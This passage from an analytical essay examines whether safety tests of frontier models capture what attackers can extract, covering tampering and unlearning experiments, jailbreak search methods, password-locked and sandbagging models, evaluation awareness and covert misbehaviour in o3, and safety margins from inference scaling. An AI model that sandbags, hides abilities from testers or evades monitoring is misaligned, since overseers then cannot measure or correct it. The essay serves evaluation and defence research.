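Anthropic vets customers for Mythos through two programmes, the Life Sciences Verification Program and the Cyber Verification Program. When Mythos 5.1 came out, approved users could get it with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add it to the cyber programme soon. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes and was inviting organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work to apply through them for Mythos 5.2.

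The programmes complicate premise 3, because an attacker might lie on an application or take over an approved organisation's account. That attacker would be using Mythos and would have more access than a tester who had only tried Fable. Anthropic's results with the safeguards off are realistic for this attacker. The company says its cyber results for Mythos 5.1 reflect what people with that access can use.

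Vetting customers is a safeguard that testers can't examine by sending prompts. They would have to submit false applications and see how many were approved, or try to break into approved customers' accounts. Even a complete test of the public product would not show whether an attacker could get access in these ways.

All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use the same weights in a much narrower way, through Claude Security. This product runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. It limits what customers can ask for, so a test of either Fable or Mythos would not describe it well.

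### Attackers who combine models

Testers usually examine one model at a time, but attackers can also use an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker who combines such a model with a more capable closed one can get much further than direct requests to the closed model suggest. They argue that developers need to track use across a whole account to detect this.

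Trajectory Labs had a similar result with Fable 5.1. It got no complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions it obtained one with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic would have recorded no complete exploits if it had counted only what Fable produced unaided.

Whether those four sessions are worrying depends on what the weaker model could have done alone. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the closed model's help, minus the share the weak model completes without it. Anthropic expects less capable models would do about as well unaided on these tasks, which would put the uplift near zero. That is plausible for publicly documented flaws, the kind Trajectory Labs used, but we can infer less from it about harder targets. Directly comparing results with and without Fable would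 be better evidence than Anthropic's expectation.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Extra access makes some results too high for the public product, and safeguards make others too low for the model itself, so one number is rarely enough. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose that companies publish two. The pre-mitigation result, from a version that refuses nothing, estimates the harm somebody could do if the safeguards failed or if they had the weights. The post-mitigation result, from the version with safeguards, estimates the harm somebody could do through the restricted product.

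Bowen and colleagues treat both results as lower bounds, since testers may not draw out everything the model can do and new jailbreaks keep appearing. Combining them gives four cases:

| | The product reliably refuses | The product often complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No dangerous ability found before safeguards** | Probably safe to offer through an API or even to release openly | Possibly safe to offer now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
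| **Dangerous ability found before safeguards** | Possibly safe through a restricted API, if the developer protects the weights and is careful about fine-tuning | Not safe to offer in any form without stronger safeguards |

The researchers tried the idea on four models from 2024. As outsiders, they had no access to versions from before safety mitigations were added, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but answered only 55% and 45% of the multiple-choice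 questions correctly.

Either number alone would have been misleading, because o1 was level with GPT-4o on ability but with the two weaker models on refusals. The experiment is small, however, and 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers. The verdict also depends on the threshold chosen. If 60% correct is too dangerous, o1 and GPT-4o both have dangerous abilities, but if the threshold is 80%, none of the four models does. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a safety assessment.

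One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the model can't do anything dangerous, refusals hardly matter, and if the product reliably refuses, customers can't reach the dangerous abilities. Bowen and colleagues reply that companies also have to plan ahead. Refusal rates on a harmless model help show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and a product that always refuses may still have weights worth stealing. The objection has some force for a decision about API access alone, but it depends on nobody getting past the safeguards, which a limited number of failed attempts can't establish.

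Another objection is that making a helpful-only version just for testing creates a file that would be especially useful to a thief. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can handle this risk. They also accept that their proposal addresses misuse and does little to detect a model that deceives its testers.

In one survey of company reports, OpenAI's report on o1 gave results both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, while Anthropic reported results only for a "low-refusal" version of its models. Meta described some tests as "without guardrails" even though the models still refused some requests. Outside testers mostly had access only to the version with safeguards.

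Bowen and colleagues want a third kind of result, on how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attack. A product can refuse every plain request and still comply when an attacker persists. Such a result would be useful only if the company also reported how many attempts the testers made, how varied those attempts were, and whether bans applied.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic's report on version 5.1 comes fairly close to the proposal. It gives Mythos's scores with the safeguards off and describes the attacks on Fable, in some cases with the number of hours or prompts. But Mythos still has refusal training, so its scores are not fully pre-mitigation by Bowen and colleagues' definition. The two sets of tests also used different tasks, so we can't calculate from them how much of the model's hacking ability the safeguards keep from the public.

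## Whether deeper access helps when attackers have only the API

Premise 4 requires testers to search at least as well as attackers will. More time, more attempts and access to the model's internals all improve a search, but attackers on the API don't get that access. Testers can use it to compute a better prompt from the gradients. Any customer could type the same prompt, so a harmful answer to it is direct evidence of danger through the API. Testers can also change the model by altering its activations or fine-tuning it. An attacker limited to prompts can't do that, so a harmful answer from a changed model is evidence of danger through the API only if there is some reason to link the changed model's behavior to what prompts can get from the original.

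### How white-box testers find more

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that customers can only use as a black box. Their main reason is that gradients guide the search. A black-box tester changes a prompt, sees the output and guesses what to try next, while a white-box tester can calculate which changes would make a harmful answer more likely. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Several methods get around this, for example by using gradients to pick promising word swaps and then testing them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to write them.

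Attackers can also use gradients without access to the closed model's weights, by computing a prompt on an open-weight model and sending it to the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 worked this way. When testers write all their prompts by hand, they search less effectively than these attackers, and premise 4 fails. But testers can use an open-weight model as well, so these attacks are only a weak argument for giving testers deeper access to the closed one.

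Even grey-box access can help with rare failures. If a model begins a harmful answer with a particular phrase once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only text will probably need thousands of attempts to see it. If the interface returns log-probabilities for text the tester supplies, the tester can calculate the rate from one request by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens. Charnock and colleagues mention this kind of variance reduction as a benefit of deeper access. The method works only for phrases the tester thinks to check.

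A model's internals can also provide evidence that it doesn't do something, which failed prompts alone can't prove. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. If a classifier can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's activations, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to their politics. An auditor might look for dangerous knowledge similarly, though the researchers acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. They also accept that some of the most effective attacks on language models come from people who write prompts or guide a program that writes them. White-box methods therefore supplement black-box searches rather than replace them.

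### The safety margin

The argument for testing a modified model is that it provides a safety margin. AI Lab Watch's blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argues that testers should get somewhat deeper access than users will, because if testers still can't draw out a dangerous ability, that is stronger evidence that users won't either. It suggests giving testers a helpful-only version without filters and, ideally, permission to fine-tune. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to designing a building to carry several times its expected load.

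If D is the most that testers draw out of the model with deeper access, the equivalence claim requires A ≤ D instead of A ≤ T. This is easier to satisfy because D is usually higher than T. But A can still exceed D, because testers may fine-tune badly and get less out of the model than a clever prompt would.

A success with deeper access is also harder to interpret than a failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that users could get some dangerous ability through the API. That figure and the others in the first two rows are invented, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

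| | Testers who can only prompt | Testers who can fine-tune |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that testers succeed if users could | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that testers succeed if users couldn't | 0% | 40% |
| Chance that users could, after testers fail | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that users could, after testers succeed | 100% | 20% |

The testers' failure is more reassuring when they could fine-tune the model. But their success only raises the original 10% to 20%, because fine-tuning often draws out abilities that no prompt would reach. How useful the margin is depends on how often fine-tuning does this, which has to be measured.

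### An experiment with 65 models

Che and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and measured what remained with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25. They saved eight versions from each method at different points in training and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

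They then attacked every version in 11 ways. Five attacks add text to the prompt. Two compute the text from gradients, one searches for likely sequences of words, one has another language model write and improve the text, and one uses a preface written by hand. The other six tamper with the model. Two alter its activations or the numbers that represent its input, one deletes 15% of the weights, and one fine-tunes on harmless Wikipedia text. The last two fine-tune on biology papers, changing either all the weights or a small set of added ones.

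To compare the methods, the researchers calculated an unlearning score:

(fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio score − score from guessing)

An unlearning score of 1 means the model has lost all the hazardous knowledge and nothing else. Representation rerouting, which trains the model to shift its internal states on hazardous topics in unrelated directions, scored highest. It cut the WMDP-Bio score by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so its unlearning score is 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. The table shows the best version from each method.

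| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
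| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PullBack and project | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Only tamper attack resistance held up fairly well against tampering, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent. For all the methods that kept the model useful, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points within 16 steps. (The paper's main text puts every fine-tuning run at 16 steps or fewer, but its appendix lists some of 25 and 50.) A single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those examples came from papers on non-hazardous biology, which could hardly have taught the model hazardous biology in one step, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

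The researchers also examined whether tampering could help predict the success of unforeseen prompt attacks. The unlearning training hadn't included the five prompt attacks, so these could stand in for unforeseen ones. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Success with the other four kinds of tampering tended to correlate with the success of prompt attacks.

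The researchers then used linear regression to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack on each model from the results of other attacks, leaving out one prompt attack and one unlearning method at a time. Including some tampering attacks among four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, an increase from about 59% to 69% of variance explained. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of how well prompt attacks do on average.

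UK AISI supplied its own prompt attack as a tougher test. Most of the team had no access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Only the results of pruning (deleting weights) and fine-tuning on harmless data still correlated with the attack's success.

### Reading 0.28 and 0.66

For representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the score from 0.26 to 0.28, and tampering raised it to 0.66. A defender of API-level testing could argue that 0.28 reflects the risk from ordinary customers and is barely better than guessing. They could add that two of the prompt attacks used gradients, which API customers lack, so the search was in that respect stronger than a customer's. On this view, the 0.66 matters only if attackers can fine-tune the model, either as paying customers or with stolen weights.

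A critic can say that the model still has the knowledge and that someone may yet find a prompt that elicits it. The search for prompts was also narrow. Each attack had to find a single piece of text that worked for every question when sent in one message, and the gradient-based attacks ran for only 10 to 50 steps. A real attacker could work on one question for weeks and hold a long conversation with the model about it.

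I think the table favours the defender on one point, because the size of the tampering result is a poor predictor of the size of the prompt result.

RMU lost 0.08 to prompts and 0.31 to tampering, while representation rerouting lost 0.02 to prompts and 0.40 to tampering. A developer who ranked the two by tampering alone would choose RMU, even though it lost more to prompts. The 0.66 is therefore a reasonable guess at an upper limit but a poor forecast of what customers will get.

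Tampering attacks don't always set an upper limit on how well prompt attacks can do. On the original model, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack 0.71. Che and colleagues also tried to jailbreak nine models, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine, but with so few models the researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and prompting. Single-turn tampering generally did no better than Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its prompts over several turns. The results were also specific to the task, as success at recovering WMDP-Bio knowledge only weakly predicted scores on a separate biology test from UK AISI.

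All 65 models came from one small model, so replications on larger ones would be very valuable. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide a partial replication in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters with nine kinds of tampering, then extended the work to models of 32 and 70 billion. They ran 40 trials per model and attack to find good settings, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. All 21 models ended up with harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, which supports the finding that tampering defeats safeguards. But the benchmark is for open-weight models and does not include a comparison with new prompt attacks, so it does not test Che and colleagues' predictive claim.

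The TamperBench results also show a weakness in the safety margin. If fine-tuning removes refusals from practically every model, testers who can fine-tune will almost always get compliance, so their success doesn't show how well a product is guarded. The margin is much more useful for testing capability. If a model still can't plan a cyberattack after competent fine-tuning, a customer probably can't get a plan out of it by prompting.

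It matters that the tampering is competent. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of defences whose developers often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, although other teams could break the best of them in several hundred. Tampering can also overstate the risk. Without the 10% limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost so much of their ability that they would have been of little use to an attacker.

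### Models that hide an ability

In one situation, fine-tuning can reveal exactly what someone could get through the API. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An attacker who knows the password can get the strong performance through the API alone, while a tester who doesn't know it could send prompts for months and see only the weak performance. Here, A is greater than T even though the attacker and the tester have equal access.

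The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one part of a task also unlocked other parts, and sometimes abilities locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, often still recovered most of the performance. The method is less dependable when nobody can supply good examples, as might happen if the model's hidden skill exceeds any human expert's.

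Researchers use passwords of this kind in experiments to simulate a realistic concern. A model that can detect that it is being tested might underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A developer could also train a model to do this, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could catch models sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A red team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Cedar imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on most tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double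 negatives, to mislead the auditors.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes that look for deception in a model's activations. They classified one model in five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. Prompting misled them because unrelated text, including Bible verses, sometimes improved honest models as much as sandbagging ones. The probes did flag Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives. The auditors couldn't tell when to trust the probes and didn't act on them, so white-box access helped little in this phase.

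The second phase gave the auditors 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on one worked example of a task was enough to bring out Cedar's full performance, and the auditors identified it as a sandbagger. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. Later analysis showed that this training would have worked on Oak too. Training the models not to refuse recovered no hidden performance from either sandbagger, so the extra access outside testers usually get, a helpful-only version of the model, might not help against sandbagging at all.

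The auditors' poor score matters less for premise 4 than it seems, because a tester who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher result and doesn't need to know whether the lower one was deliberate. The more relevant problem is that training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. A developer who used the trained score to estimate the API risk would have overestimated what someone with the password could get from the model. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models trained to sandbag may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to.

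### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently without a hidden password, because the situation looks like a test. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts designed to make models more aware of being tested made them underperform on purpose more often. On coding tasks, however, models stated in their chain of thought that they meant to underperform and then produced correct code anyway. If that holds more widely, hacking tests that require a working program may be less vulnerable to sandbagging than written questions about biology.

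Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, cites such behaviour to argue that black-box tests are no longer enough. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, Apollo edited the model's reasoning partway through a task, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it inserted them.

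Reading the chain of thought can also miss signs that a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview wrote about being tested in 0.8% of cases, while its activations showed unspoken signs of awareness in 6.5%. Apollo wants outside testers to have access to activations, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its activations, where the developer can do so.

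This is a strong case for the risk Apollo has in mind, which is a model that deceives its developer and escapes control. It is weaker for the equivalence claim, because the o3 figures measure what the model did unprompted and don't show that it was hiding a skill a malicious customer could have used. It is still plausible that the model might reveal more to a criminal than to a tester, because the criminal's request may look more like real use. Black-box testers can reduce this problem by making their tests more realistic, but they can't easily check whether they succeeded if the model's output doesn't show whether it suspected a test.

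### What deeper access costs

Deeper access also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who examine a developer's classifiers will learn how to get past them, and that this knowledge could leak. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to carry out an attack. Protecting against these risks takes staff time, and a company may not have people with the right experience.

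The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to map these risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates seven types of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A high rating means the access is a primary means of causing the harm, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The three types most relevant here are sending prompts, reading the model's internals, and changing those internals, which includes fine-tuning.

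| Risk | Prompts and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding its capabilities elsewhere | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulation of the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
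| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after the test | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model carries the most risk of any access type, yet fine-tuning worked best in the experiments on hidden abilities. Their rating, however, covers everything from a small fine-tuning job to full control of the weights. Testers can't corrupt the model that customers use if they fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards. The RUSI paper recommends sandboxed fine-tuning along these lines, as well as logins that expire automatically and security checks on testing organisations.

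The ratings are only indicative, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge. They reflect expert judgement, not measured rates of leaks, and Google supported the project and has a commercial interest in how much access outsiders get. The matrix also omits the benefits of access, so it can't show whether a given risk is worth taking.

Some arrangements would give testers most of the benefit of deeper access while keeping the weights under the developer's control. For example, testers could work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this format but considered it unfeasible at the time. Casper and colleagues think on-site testers could pose less risk of leaks than a company's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

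Casper and colleagues also describe a remote option, in which testers develop their methods on a mock version of the model and the developer then runs the code on the real one. This would suit fine-tuning well, since the testers would need to see only the scores. But they would have to trust the developer to run their code on the right model and report the results honestly. A company that wanted to hide an ability, as Volkswagen hid its emissions, could easily do so.

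## Improvements in elicitation after a test

Premise 5 requires a test result to stay valid for as long as the model matters. But customers may get more out of a model a year after release than testers did before release, even if the developer never changes the weights. People write better prompts, connect the model to more tools, build better agent software around it, let it work longer on each task, or divide a task between several copies of it. In the equivalence claim's notation, T stops rising when testing ends, while A can keep rising towards C, the ceiling for anyone who can only prompt.

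### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts improvements in elicitation into five types: tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing between several candidate answers, and better fine-tuning data. An ordinary API customer can use versions of the first four, but only some APIs offer the access needed for the fifth.

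The researchers compared techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C scores as well with a technique as a model trained with a larger amount C′ scores without it, the gain is C′/C. For example, GPT-3.5 inside an agent called LATS, which explores several solutions and learns from failed ones, beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on a coding benchmark. GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 10. The table gives four examples from the survey.

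| Technique | How it works | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, compared with plain use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot prompting | The prompt includes a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | The model works step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| LATS agent | The agent searches among possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
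| Verification | A fine-tuned model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. Many of the gains are also narrow, and combining techniques probably yields less than the product of their separate gains. Still, the LATS result means that a test of GPT-3.5 with plain prompts would have understated its coding ability by about one model generation.

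METR (2024) found a much smaller effect in an experiment with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It spent considerable effort improving the agent software around the model, using 195 tasks in areas such as coding and question answering. The best agent had more tools and generated eight possible actions at every step. It took the action that a separate model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, scored highest. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

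OpenAI's further training had improved performance far more. With the same simple agent, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version solved 30%. This supports premise 5 fairly well, because the larger gain came from changes to the weights, which only OpenAI could make and which it could test before release. METR cautioned that it had tried only some of the obvious techniques and that its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities.

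A developer can change what a model is able to do without changing its name, so a test result for one checkpoint, or saved version, is weak evidence about the next. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

### Larger budgets for the same model

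METR's agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens per task. Recent models no longer level off so early on cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports joint work with the company Irregular, found that these models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of the institute's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

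UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the gain as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability. On the institute's cyber tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

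A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, every model would have failed, including those that could complete the attack with more tokens.

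Larger token budgets help much less on some other tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than published tests normally allow. The table shows the average gains.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
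| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models gained almost nothing on HealthBench from about 600 times as many tokens, which makes it the clearest case where a larger budget hardly matters. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weaker evidence that budget doesn't matter, because published tests of those benchmarks already use large budgets. When UK AISI instead measured the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on them rose by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

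Feedback explains part of the difference. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added about 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they didn't. An attacker trying to break into a server gets this feedback from each attempt, because an exploit either works or fails. Somebody asking for help with a pathogen can't check the answer without a laboratory, and may not know which of several answers to trust. Old cyber results are therefore probably less dependable than old biology results.

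Most of these gains required no new technique. A tester with enough money could have found them on the day of the test, so they are partly a failure of premise 4, which requires testers to search as well as attackers do. They become a problem for premise 5 as tokens get cheaper, because a run that only a government would pay for this year may be within a criminal's budget next year, even if the model hasn't changed.

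The defender can also point out that these are measurements of capability, and an attacker on the API still has to get past the safeguards. An agent that spends 50 million tokens on breaking into a network gives the developer many more chances to detect it than a single question does. On Fable, the cyber filter would have to miss the activity throughout the run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also says that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that the computing used in training still limits what a model can do. That suggests a ceiling exists, but it doesn't show how far below the ceiling a given test stopped.

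### Better agent software

Evidence on agent software is more mixed. METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose agents were limiting models' performance by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple agent in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat METR's more elaborate agent, in which copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate them, in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million barely changed the model's time horizon.

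The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found larger differences on software tasks when it compared Codex with an agent that could only type commands into a terminal.

| Model | Plain terminal agent | Codex | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

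The small nano model scored higher in Codex than the full GPT-5.4 did in the plain agent. A tester who cleared nano because it was the weakest of the three in the plain agent would have underestimated what it could do when customers ran it in Codex. For the older GPT-5, scores in the two agents differed by about 25 points.

Opus 4.5 also scored much higher with Claude Code on a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard, describes the result as drastically better than that of the organisers' own agent. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists a score of 77.78%, and the organisers declared the benchmark solved after also correcting some grading errors. METR also tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code but found no gain. The most likely explanation is that the benefit depends on the tasks and on how good the testers' own agent was to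 begin with.

Better software can also make an attack cheaper without making it more likely to succeed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of agent software changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. A safety test that records only success rates would miss this difference in cost, which could matter a lot to an attacker with little money.

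Testers who upgrade their methods have to decide what to do with old scores. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI improved its agent software, test environments and token limits for a coding benchmark. Its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models performed significantly better when re-evaluated, and its default graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade. A safety decision based on results from before such an upgrade would also need to be reassessed.

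### How large a safety margin would have to be

METR (2024) recommended in its elicitation guidelines that a test score represent the performance people could get from the model with plausible later improvements. If the test can't include those improvements, the developer has to allow for them in its safety margin, which is the gap between the score at which it acts and the score at which it thinks the model becomes dangerous.

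Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous for general release once it can complete 4-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time. This limit is invented, but the measurements are UK AISI's. The developer tests the model with 2.5 million tokens per task and gets a horizon of 40 minutes, which looks very safe. An attacker who spends 50 million tokens per task gets 4 hours from the same model. To catch this in the cheaper test, the developer would have had to act at:

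4 hours × (40 minutes / 4 hours) = 40 minutes

That is a sixfold margin. The best models' horizon rose from 2 hours to 14, so they would need a sevenfold margin, and the developer would have to act at a horizon of about 34 minutes. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a margin that was right for one model may be too small for its successor.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the best models' horizon, measured with 2.5 million tokens, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sixfold increase from 40 minutes to 4 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, or 12 months. A developer who waited for the 2.5-million-token test to show 4 hours would therefore act about a year after attackers with larger token budgets had reached that level. Models released since that estimate have outpaced the trend, which would shorten the delay.

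In this case, the developer would do better to run the larger test than to guess the margin. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which is very little for a company that sells a leading model. Longer tasks and more expensive models would cost more. Even after testing at the larger budget, the developer would still need to add a margin for undiscovered techniques, which the results on agent software suggest could be anywhere from zero to 25 points.

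Testers can also extend their conclusions to the near future. METR judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, METR checked it against that forecast and found that it was a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. Someone has to check such a forecast, but this is easier than checking a numerical margin.

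### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test as a lower bound and calls for safety margins. For example, the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule it out.

When OpenAI approves a model, it records why it considers the risk acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A useful entry might be the release of agent software that greatly improves hacking scores. This is a sensible way to handle premise 5 because staff then know what to look for after release. But the framework says only that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment, so the record is useful only if someone watches for these conditions and acts on them.

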